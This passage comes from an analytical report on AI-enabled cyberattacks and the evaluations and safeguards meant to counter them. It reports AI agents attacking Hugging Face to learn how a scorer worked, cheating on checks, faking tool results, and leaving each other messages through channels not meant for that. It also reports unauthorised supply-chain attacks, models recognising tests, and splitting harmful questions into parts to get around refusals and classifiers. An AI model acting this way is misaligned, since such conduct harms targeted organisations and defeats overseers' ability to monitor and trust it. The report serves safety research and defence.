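Like Hugging Face, other investigators had evidence only from the victim's side. The security company Sysdig reported an attack in which an AI agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds and later destroyed a database. Sysdig inferred the agent's role from the attack code, which contained written reasoning about targets. Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’* concludes that nobody has to tell this attacker to attack. The evidence does not establish this, because an agent instructed to extort money could also reason about which target to hit next.

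Most of the organisations behind these reports sell security services, AI models or both, and dramatic findings help sales. The FBI and Malbear Labs are exceptions. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the headlines than the details, since Trend Micro reported how little the fraudster it described earned, and Symantec made clear that its decoy ran nothing.

| Attack | Setting the goal | Decomposition | Carrying out the steps | Error correction | Main evidence |
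|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake veteran | One man | The man, with much of the technical design by Gemini | Gemini | The man noticed the posting errors; Gemini repaired them and most server faults | Exposed server |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Criminals | Probably the criminals | AI probably found the flaw and wrote the exploit | Unknown; mistakes remained | The exploit's code |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | State-sponsored group | The group's software; Claude within each phase | Mostly Claude; a person directed the final download | Claude, with people at key decisions | Anthropic's records |
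| Cloud intrusion | One attacker | Prepared playbooks, perhaps partly by AI | Agents, after the initial break-in | Agents | Google's investigation |
| Operation Snowball | One operator | Agent, within limits the operator set | Agent | Agent | Exposed folder |
| Symantec's captured agent | Its operators | AI model, by design | AI model and its tools, by design; no attack observed | AI model, by design | Decoy |
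| exploit_agent | Its operator | Whoever built the system | Agents found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Not reported | Exposed server |
| ARTEX attacks | Each user | ARTEX's design and its agents | Agents | Mostly agents | FBI alert and decoys |

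## Which dangers belong to which threat model?

The man behind the fake veteran had to sleep, needed some skill, and could go to prison. Limits like these restrain any operation a person directs. They are weaker in a delegated operation, and some disappear when an agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. The last column of the table shows the main basis for each comparison.

| Limit | Human-directed assembly | Delegated operation | Autonomous agency | Main support |
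|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A person directs and checks throughout | A person starts it and looks in | Needs no person | Arithmetic and a few cases |
| Skill | Needs a capable planner | Needs little, with a ready-made system | Needs none from a person | Evidence |
| Deterrence | Works on the person | Works on the person, if police find them | Works only on whoever runs the agent | Mostly argument |
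| Refusal | Human helpers and AI tools can refuse | The agent can refuse | Some agents may refuse to join others | Mixed evidence |
| Predictability | Motive is a good guide | Motive suggests the goal but not the methods | Motive may be no guide | One detailed case |
| Shared failure | The person may notice a fault | One fault can affect many operations | One fault can start many incidents | Mostly argument |

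### How many operations can one person run?

If an operation needs *h* minutes of a person's time per hour, that person can run at most 60/*h* operations at once. The limit is 1.3 operations at 45 minutes and 10 at 6 minutes. The practical number is lower, because two operations will sometimes need the person at the same moment.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the same limit in another way. If AI does a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). However fast the AI is, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 5-fold if AI does 80% of the work and 10-fold if it does 90%. A person who still does 10% of the work spends 6 minutes on what used to take an hour, and can either finish one operation ten times as fast or run ten at the old speed. The last few human tasks matter most, because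 going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10-fold to 100-fold.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. Amdahl's law is based on shares of working time, so this estimate would limit the gain to 5- to 10-fold only if AI's share of the time was the same. The gain could have been much larger if the operators' few decisions took minutes, or smaller if they spent days checking credentials that Claude had made up.

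When *h* reaches zero, computing budgets, the number of reachable targets and the speed of the defenders replace attention as the limits. The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence of each. METR found that the agent that started the July message board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget and then organised much of the research into cheating. OpenAI paid for all this computing, whereas a criminal would have to buy or steal it, as the operators of Symantec's captured agent planned to do.

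The defenders had little time because, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Human attention limits defenders too, and Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

### Who could attack, and who would?

Cheap specialist tools let more people carry out attacks, but a person still has to plan them. Suppose 1,000 people want to break into a company. Ten can do the technical work, and 50, including those ten, can plan a break-in and judge the results. Tools that do the technical work raise the number of capable attackers from 10 to 50, while an agent that also plans and corrects mistakes could raise it to 1,000.

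These numbers are invented, but both increases have some support. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) argues that narrow tools, such as password-guessing programs, could lower the barriers to crime if many people adopt them. The FBI's alert on ARTEX supports the larger increase, although 1,000 may be too high, since the novice in the Talos study could not repair an AI-written tool.

Delegation may also make more people willing to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. When people reported ten rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit",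 about 15% chose full accuracy. The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without spelling it out.

Setting the dial resembles delegating an operation, and writing the rules resembles directing each step. However, any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, and no one could earn more than 60 cents, so the experiment does not show that delegation turns honest people into serious criminals. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as users of agents usually do, only about a quarter asked for cheating, so the effect seems to depend on how easily people can stay vague.

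With autonomous agency, the number of people with bad intentions matters less than the number of agents in use. If agents did a million tasks a day and one in ten million led to a serious attack, there would be an attack every ten days on average. What agents can do depends on their tools. Stein examined 177,436 published tools and estimated that tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Download counts do not measure how often agents called the tools, and most of these tools served medium-stakes tasks.

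### Can punishment deter an attack?

A criminal who weighs gain against punishment will hold back if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000, prison would be as bad as losing $200,000, and the chance of getting caught is 5%. The expected penalty is also $10,000, so the criminal would only break even on average. If AI lets the same person run ten such frauds, the gain rises to $100,000, but the chance of getting caught at least once rises only to 40%, and the expected penalty to $80,000. The threat of prison then no longer deters them, unless courts punish ten frauds considerably more harshly than one.

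When someone delegates an operation to a machine, there is still a person to punish. There may also be more evidence against that person because, as Köbis and colleagues point out, delegating to machines may leave more of a record than delegating to people. The session transcripts from Operation Snowball are an example. Social disapproval might be weaker, though. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that people may judge someone more leniently for a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine instead of a human, but the measured difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

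An agent has no money or freedom to lose, and it may respond to the risk of detection by hiding its behavior instead of stopping. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating. METR found deliberately faked tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the ones it saw were crude tests that anyone would notice.

Deterrence and bargaining also require knowing who is responsible. A company can negotiate with a gang that demands a ransom, but the agents made no demand. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Penalties could still make companies more careful with their agents, but only about risks the companies recognise.

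### Helpers who might refuse

Large crimes have usually needed many helpers. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to go along, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of these people, so a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

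The report describes three ways this could happen. Military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Insiders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. All three involve AI that is more broadly capable than people, so the case for them rests on argument, although it is documented that past coups needed helpers.

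Replacing human helpers with AI can make refusals less likely to stop a plot. If a plot needs 20 people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all 20 will cooperate only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, with the same 10% chance of refusing but all responding alike, all 20 will cooperate 90% of the time. The real difference would probably be smaller, since a plot can survive some refusals and human helpers also influence one another.

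AI systems could also refuse to help, which would restore some of the protection that human helpers provide. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to take severely harmful actions even if asked, and to decline openly as a "transparent conscientious objector". The protection would still be incomplete, because a reluctant official can also work slowly or badly without admitting it, while Anthropic tells Claude not to do deliberately poor work in secret. A plotter would therefore at least know which helper to replace.

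How often models refuse depends heavily on the request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites a test of eight models on 322 prompts that asked for violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, but the paper describes their ability to refuse as fragile.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) asked 24 models for help in taking power from somebody, without specifying a method. The models refused 23.6% of requests on average. Refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, so the models helped more often than not even in the most serious category. Many of the requests were milder than a coup, partial help counted as help, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent.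 That could hinder a plotter who uses one agent to direct others, unless the agent pretends to be human.

Only Köbis and colleagues compared people and AI models directly. People followed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Four AI models followed about 60% of these instructions in a tax-reporting task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the stakes were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about what current models would do in a coup.

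Refusals by public products are also a poor guide to how models would behave under the plotters' control. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies, found that a simple authoritarian standing instruction greatly increased these tendencies, and that only 2 of 17 models were robust to it. The leaders in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument could write such instructions and perhaps retrain the model. The objection is therefore weaker for these leaders, who are the report's main concern, than for outsiders.

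A participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI systems with that power, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take it for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could turn a case of misuse into one of misalignment by going ahead.

### Guessing what the attacker wants

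Investigators often begin by asking who gains from a crime. The fake veteran wanted cryptocurrency, which explains his choice of audience, and a bank can expect thieves to target its payment system. When someone delegates an operation to an AI agent, their motive still helps predict the goal, but the agent's methods may surprise even them.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, which no one would have predicted from a list of ordinary motives. Hugging Face did not work this out even afterwards. It sorted the attackers' actions into some 6,280 clusters and concluded that the agents had come to steal test solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many agents did want solutions, but METR needed the agents' written reasoning to find the more common aim.

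An attacker can have a strange aim and still behave predictably. On 13 May, two months before the attack, an OpenAI agent that was missing a file searched Hugging Face's website and tried to find the file with somebody's exposed access token. On 26 May, other agents used such tokens to create a repository there. Someone who had read the records of these events could have guessed that agents would come back, but only OpenAI had the records. Victims can also protect login details without guessing the attacker's motive, because those details are useful for almost any goal.

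### The same fault in every copy

A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand criminals rarely do. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of turning to a harmful method. If the chances are independent, about ten agents will do so, or perhaps 20 on a bad day. If one shared fault determines what they all do, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but a defender prepared for 20 incidents could not cope with 1,000.

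Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical. One such risk is a bank run that starts when many financial agents withdraw money at once.

OpenAI's records contain partial evidence that copies of a model share failures. During training, some agents learned to leave each other messages through channels not meant for that purpose, and training rewarded them for doing so. OpenAI restricted the service they used in early July, but within days agents running the resulting model found another way to use it as a message board. All copies of the model had the same training, yet only a small share of the agents in the tests used the board. The copies shared a tendency, but their tasks, budgets and contact with other agents affected which of them acted on it.

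Different models can also share weaknesses. *PowerBench* found that models from both American and Chinese developers refused less often, by under two percentage points, when a request would take power away from someone on the American side. Hugging Face ran into a more serious shared weakness when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

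When AI systems share a fault, a single remedy can also work on all of them. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the model family behind most of the attack. But police cannot stop every member of a criminal gang at once, and developers cannot shut down every copy of an open-weight model either.

### What defenders should stop assuming

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by a human attacker's attention and coordination. This attack alone refutes the assumption that such attacks always need a human director. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, also states that no human directed the attack.

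One counterexample does not show that such attacks are common. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of cooperating agents in the near term, but this is a forecast. The agents in July used an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and a large company's computing budget, which few criminals could match. OpenAI also recommends using more AI for defence, and it sells AI for that purpose. Still, ARTEX and exploit_agent show that criminals are already moving towards groups of cooperating agents.

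The conclusion affects practical decisions even if such attacks stay rare. A security team that expects human intruders may count on little activity at night and on some delay between the discovery of a weakness and its wider use. At Hugging Face, one agent devised a method, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours.

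## Which evaluations measure each threat?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to estimate both dangers, and each needs its own tests. For people directing specialist AI tools, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. For AI systems acting on their own, they use capability tests, which measure what an agent can do without help, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do unasked.

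### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and set both the same tasks, but give only one group access to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and the 77 people in one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

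Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either. People with AI did get further before they failed, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

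The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than a moderate one. The researchers expected 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI seems to help novices much more with knowledge tasks than with laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices using models of about the same generation were roughly four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. This result is compatible with Hong's if the models were good at supplying knowledge but not at teaching laboratory skills. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

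An expert might have gained more than these novices. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and an expert could have noticed and corrected these errors. The researchers had also done much of the planning by dividing the work into tasks, and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one operation. The trial therefore measured help with carrying out steps much more than help with planning.

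The study also tested models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models built for biology make fewer errors and developers can add tools that are easier for novices to use.

Companies use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, to find out what a skilled person could do with it. Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model speeds up researchers' work but does not produce truly novel insights. Red-teaming usually has no control group, so the experts must judge how much the model added. The result also depends on which experts take part and what resources they have.

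A developer that red-teams only its own model will miss attacks that combine several models, such as the pairing of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 that Jones and colleagues tested. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 models make 190 pairs. The results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because another company may later release a model that is dangerous in combination with it.

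### Which attacker does a test assume?

The result of any misuse test depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 5% of attempts. An attacker who can make five attempts succeeds 23% of the time, and one who can make 100 succeeds more than 99% of the time, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An evaluator who reports only the 5% figure has assumed a poor or hurried attacker, perhaps without meaning to.

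*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that evaluators state this assumption before they begin, much as medical researchers preregister their analysis plans. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time. Hong's participants had little prior knowledge, eight weeks, no organisation, and a fully equipped laboratory paid for by somebody else. That made the trial's attacker stronger than a plausible one in equipment, because a real novice would be unlikely to have such a laboratory, but weaker in expertise, because a real group might have a trained biologist.

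The paper also compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. The coding company Magic described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about, although they cannot withdraw a model if they have underestimated those attackers.

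### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known capability test, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success.

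The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can choose tasks that suit the agent would therefore do better than the horizon suggests.

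METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour jobs as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could do them in parallel. A short time horizon would therefore do little to limit an agent like the one Symantec captured, whose work consisted of many short jobs.

Horizons grew quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that, by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

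The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain because METR ran short of difficult tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

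Agents' performance on ordinary work is a useful check on these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%. An agent with a time horizon of a working week should do much better on tasks this short. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work relies on background knowledge and often has no clear finish. Breaking into a computer system is more like METR's tasks in that the attacker can usually tell whether it worked.

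### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on whole attacks in "cyber ranges", which are small simulated company networks with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit one after another. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from surveying the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

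AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Evaluation results depend on which version of a model is tested and how many tokens it can use. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a company that tests one version may later release a considerably stronger attacker under the same name. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and results were still improving at that limit. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks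 every time. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

The ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

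In all these tests, a person tells the agent what to attack. The tests measure how well the agent plans, acts and corrects its mistakes, which both a delegated operation and an autonomous attack require. A high score is therefore evidence for both dangers, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the agent would attack without being told to.

### What does an agent do unasked?

Propensity tests give an agent an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave, then record how often it misbehaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a propensity test for cheating, with 25 scenarios in which an agent could pass a check without doing the work. The rates below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, except for the CheatBench column, which comes from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.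 CheatBench is a test the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in the autumn.

| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| xAI Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Google Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |

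In Gray Swan's results, the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so a customer's choice of model affects this risk more than most precautions could. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of opportunities, an agent that meets 100 opportunities a day has a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the same reason for wanting rates very close to zero.

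In both tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok or Gemini, but each model's cheating rate differs between the tests. A model's rate depends on the situations it is tested in and the instructions it is given. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a sentence such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. OpenAI similarly found that ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions could greatly reduce the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack.

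Measuring cheating also requires defining and detecting it. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking evaluations, counting any action outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. It used an AI model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. Because this model can miss cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates. It found cheating in every evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway.

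Small cheats are at best indirect evidence about serious attacks, so AISI also tests for serious attacks. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, but a model could also be honest about its programming tasks and still attack an outside supplier. Telling these explanations apart would require running both tests on the same version.

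An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, so a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger. In one AISI experiment, an open-source agent in a sealed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person running it, despite precautions. Mazeika worries that training can also teach models to evade the monitors they know about.

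Capability tests can accidentally produce evidence of propensity. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had set out to measure ability, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack.

### How much help does an agent need?

An agent that fails alone may succeed with a little help, so measuring how much help it needs could cover both threat models. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this help in "expert bits". In information theory, picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, so the total help from an expert who makes a series of such picks is the sum of log₂ *N* over all of them.

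Suppose an agent attempts a 20-step operation and gets stuck at four steps. Each time, it proposes eight possible actions and an expert picks the right one, which supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The whole operation takes 12 bits of help. If the agent had picked at random, it would have got past all four steps with probability 2⁻¹², or once in 4,096 attempts. An expert who had to choose at all 20 steps would supply 60 bits. An agent that needs no help can run the operation without a person, and the more bits an agent needs, the closer the work comes to human-directed assembly.

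The calculation assumes that only one of the eight actions would have worked. If two would have, the agent needed only 2 bits each time, and the count overstates the help. More seriously, bits measure how much information a person supplies, not how rare the underlying knowledge is. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit whether any adult could give it or only a specialist with 20 years of experience could. An evaluator would have to run the test with helpers of different skill levels to find out how many people could direct the agent.

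Evaluators more often report partial progress. Shah and colleagues recommend dividing an agent's task into milestones, so that its ability appears to rise gradually rather than jump from failing to passing. AISI does this by counting the steps an agent completes on its ranges, and Hong and colleagues tracked their participants in a similar way. Milestones show where an agent got stuck, but not the least help it would have needed to continue.

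### The case that both kinds of test miss

The tests differ in who plans the work and who carries it out.

| Who plans | A person carries out the steps | AI carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A novice | Uplift trials, such as Hong and colleagues' | Little evidence beyond attackers' own logs |
| A skilled person | Expert red-teaming, with the model as an adviser | Jones and colleagues' model combinations; the assisted version of *AUTOPENBENCH* |
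| An AI system | Partly uplift trials, when novices follow a chatbot's instructions | METR's time horizons; AISI's ranges; cheating tests |

The middle cell on the right covers the most dangerous form of human-directed assembly, in which a skilled planner uses strong tools. Researchers have tested this case much less than the two in the opposite corners, where a novice consults a chatbot or an agent works alone. Low scores in those two cases would not show that this one is safe.

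In the earlier example of a 20-step operation, a person who repaired 80% of failures raised the weaker model's chance of success from 12% to 67%. A novice who repaired only 10% would raise it to 15%. An evaluator who tested the model alone and then with the novice would see little danger and almost no uplift.

*AUTOPENBENCH* found a large gain from a person's help, but only on tasks with known solutions. A better test would give experienced hackers an unfamiliar target and randomly assign some of them the strongest available agents and the rest older tools, to measure what the new agents add. It would be expensive because experts are scarce and well paid.

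### Separate thresholds

AI companies use safety frameworks to turn test results into decisions. These frameworks are public commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Nearly all published frameworks set capability thresholds for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The thresholds for weapons generally involve a person who wants to cause harm. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes it, the lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also distinguishes novices from experts, and Google DeepMind's of September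 2025 refers to attackers with low to medium resources.

Hong's participants resemble the people covered by Anthropic's lower threshold. Assessing the higher threshold requires evidence about skilled planners, and such evidence is scarce. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6 could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

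Thresholds for autonomy apply even when no person is trying to misuse the model. OpenAI's framework has a separate category for AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's has separate levels for AI that speeds up AI research and for models that might undermine human control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control as a separate risk from cyberattacks and weapons.

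Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's autonomy threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

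The outside estimate is close to the threshold, but its range extends well below the threshold, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the public version. The dispute still shows that a company may pass a threshold before anybody has finished measuring. Shah and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a safety buffer in which the company acts some months early. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length more than triples during a six-month buffer.

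For this threshold, METR was estimating what experts achieve with the strongest tools available, rather than autonomy, because skilled researchers at Anthropic set the goals, check results and correct the agents. Misuse tests mostly leave out this combination of experts and strong tools, which may have roughly doubled the speed of the work in this case.

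## Which safeguards work against each threat?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can try to remove it before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so other improvements had increased hacking ability much more than leaving out the data reduced it. Finding flaws in software requires many of the same skills as writing it, and companies that sell coding models want to keep those skills.

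The loss would hinder an agent working alone more than one with a person helping it. Suppose the two scores were the model's success rates at each step of a five-step attack. Without help, its chance of completing the attack would fall from 61% to 35%. If a person fixed 80% of its failed steps, the chance would fall only from 91% to 82%. Somebody who has downloaded the model can also retrain it on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Data removal is more promising where harm depends on a small body of rare knowledge with few legitimate uses, which may be true of parts of biology.

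Restricting access keeps a dangerous model away from most criminals for a while. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could then look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, which is a rough guide to how long such a head start lasts. The restriction mattered less for finding flaws, since cheap models could already do much of that. Restricting access also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while its developer is using it. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was available only inside OpenAI.

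### Why single requests reveal so little

Most public models refuse openly harmful requests. Many companies also add classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these defences hold when an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The benchmark contains 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that well-guarded models refused and weaker, unguarded models mostly got wrong.

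When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused nearly all of them, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The figure rose to 50.6% when a small open-weight model split up the questions and combined the answers. With the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 3% to 46%. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Splitting the questions worked by getting around refusals, as it did when Jones and colleagues paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2. It didn't make the models more capable, since it lowered their scores on questions they didn't refuse.

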